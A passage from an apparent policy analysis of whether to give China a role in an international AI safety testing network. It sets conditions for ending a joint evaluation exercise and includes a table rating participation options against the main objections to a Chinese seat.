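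Singapore should end the exercise if the laboratory withholds its logs, if Chinese officials block or alter its results, or if anyone tries to get into another team's systems. It should also stop if the guest keeps asking for private material after a refusal. The Chinese team could reasonably leave if a network member used the exercise to gather information about its staff or broke the agreement on publicity.

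Stopping early would do little harm, because nobody would have shared any secrets. Even a failure would be useful, because if the laboratory could not publish an embarrassing score for a French model, the members could hardly expect it to be frank about a Chinese one. If the exercise went well, the next one could test a Chinese open-weight model, ideally before its release.

### How the options fare against the main objections

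The table rates how strongly each main objection to a Chinese seat applies to each option. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that the exercise follows the plan above.

| Option | China's promises cannot be checked | Members and companies share less | Lends China legitimacy | Slows the network | Helps Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
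| Associate or observer status | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Guest in one exercise | Weak; others can rerun the tests | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Link with one institute | Depends on what they exchange | Moderate; could cost that institute access to American models | Moderate | None | Depends on what they exchange |
| Neutral party | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Weak |
| Unofficial dialogue | Weak; few promises to check | Weak | Weak | None | Weak |
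| Testing without China | None | None | None | Weak; uses testers' time | Weak; developers can read the results too |
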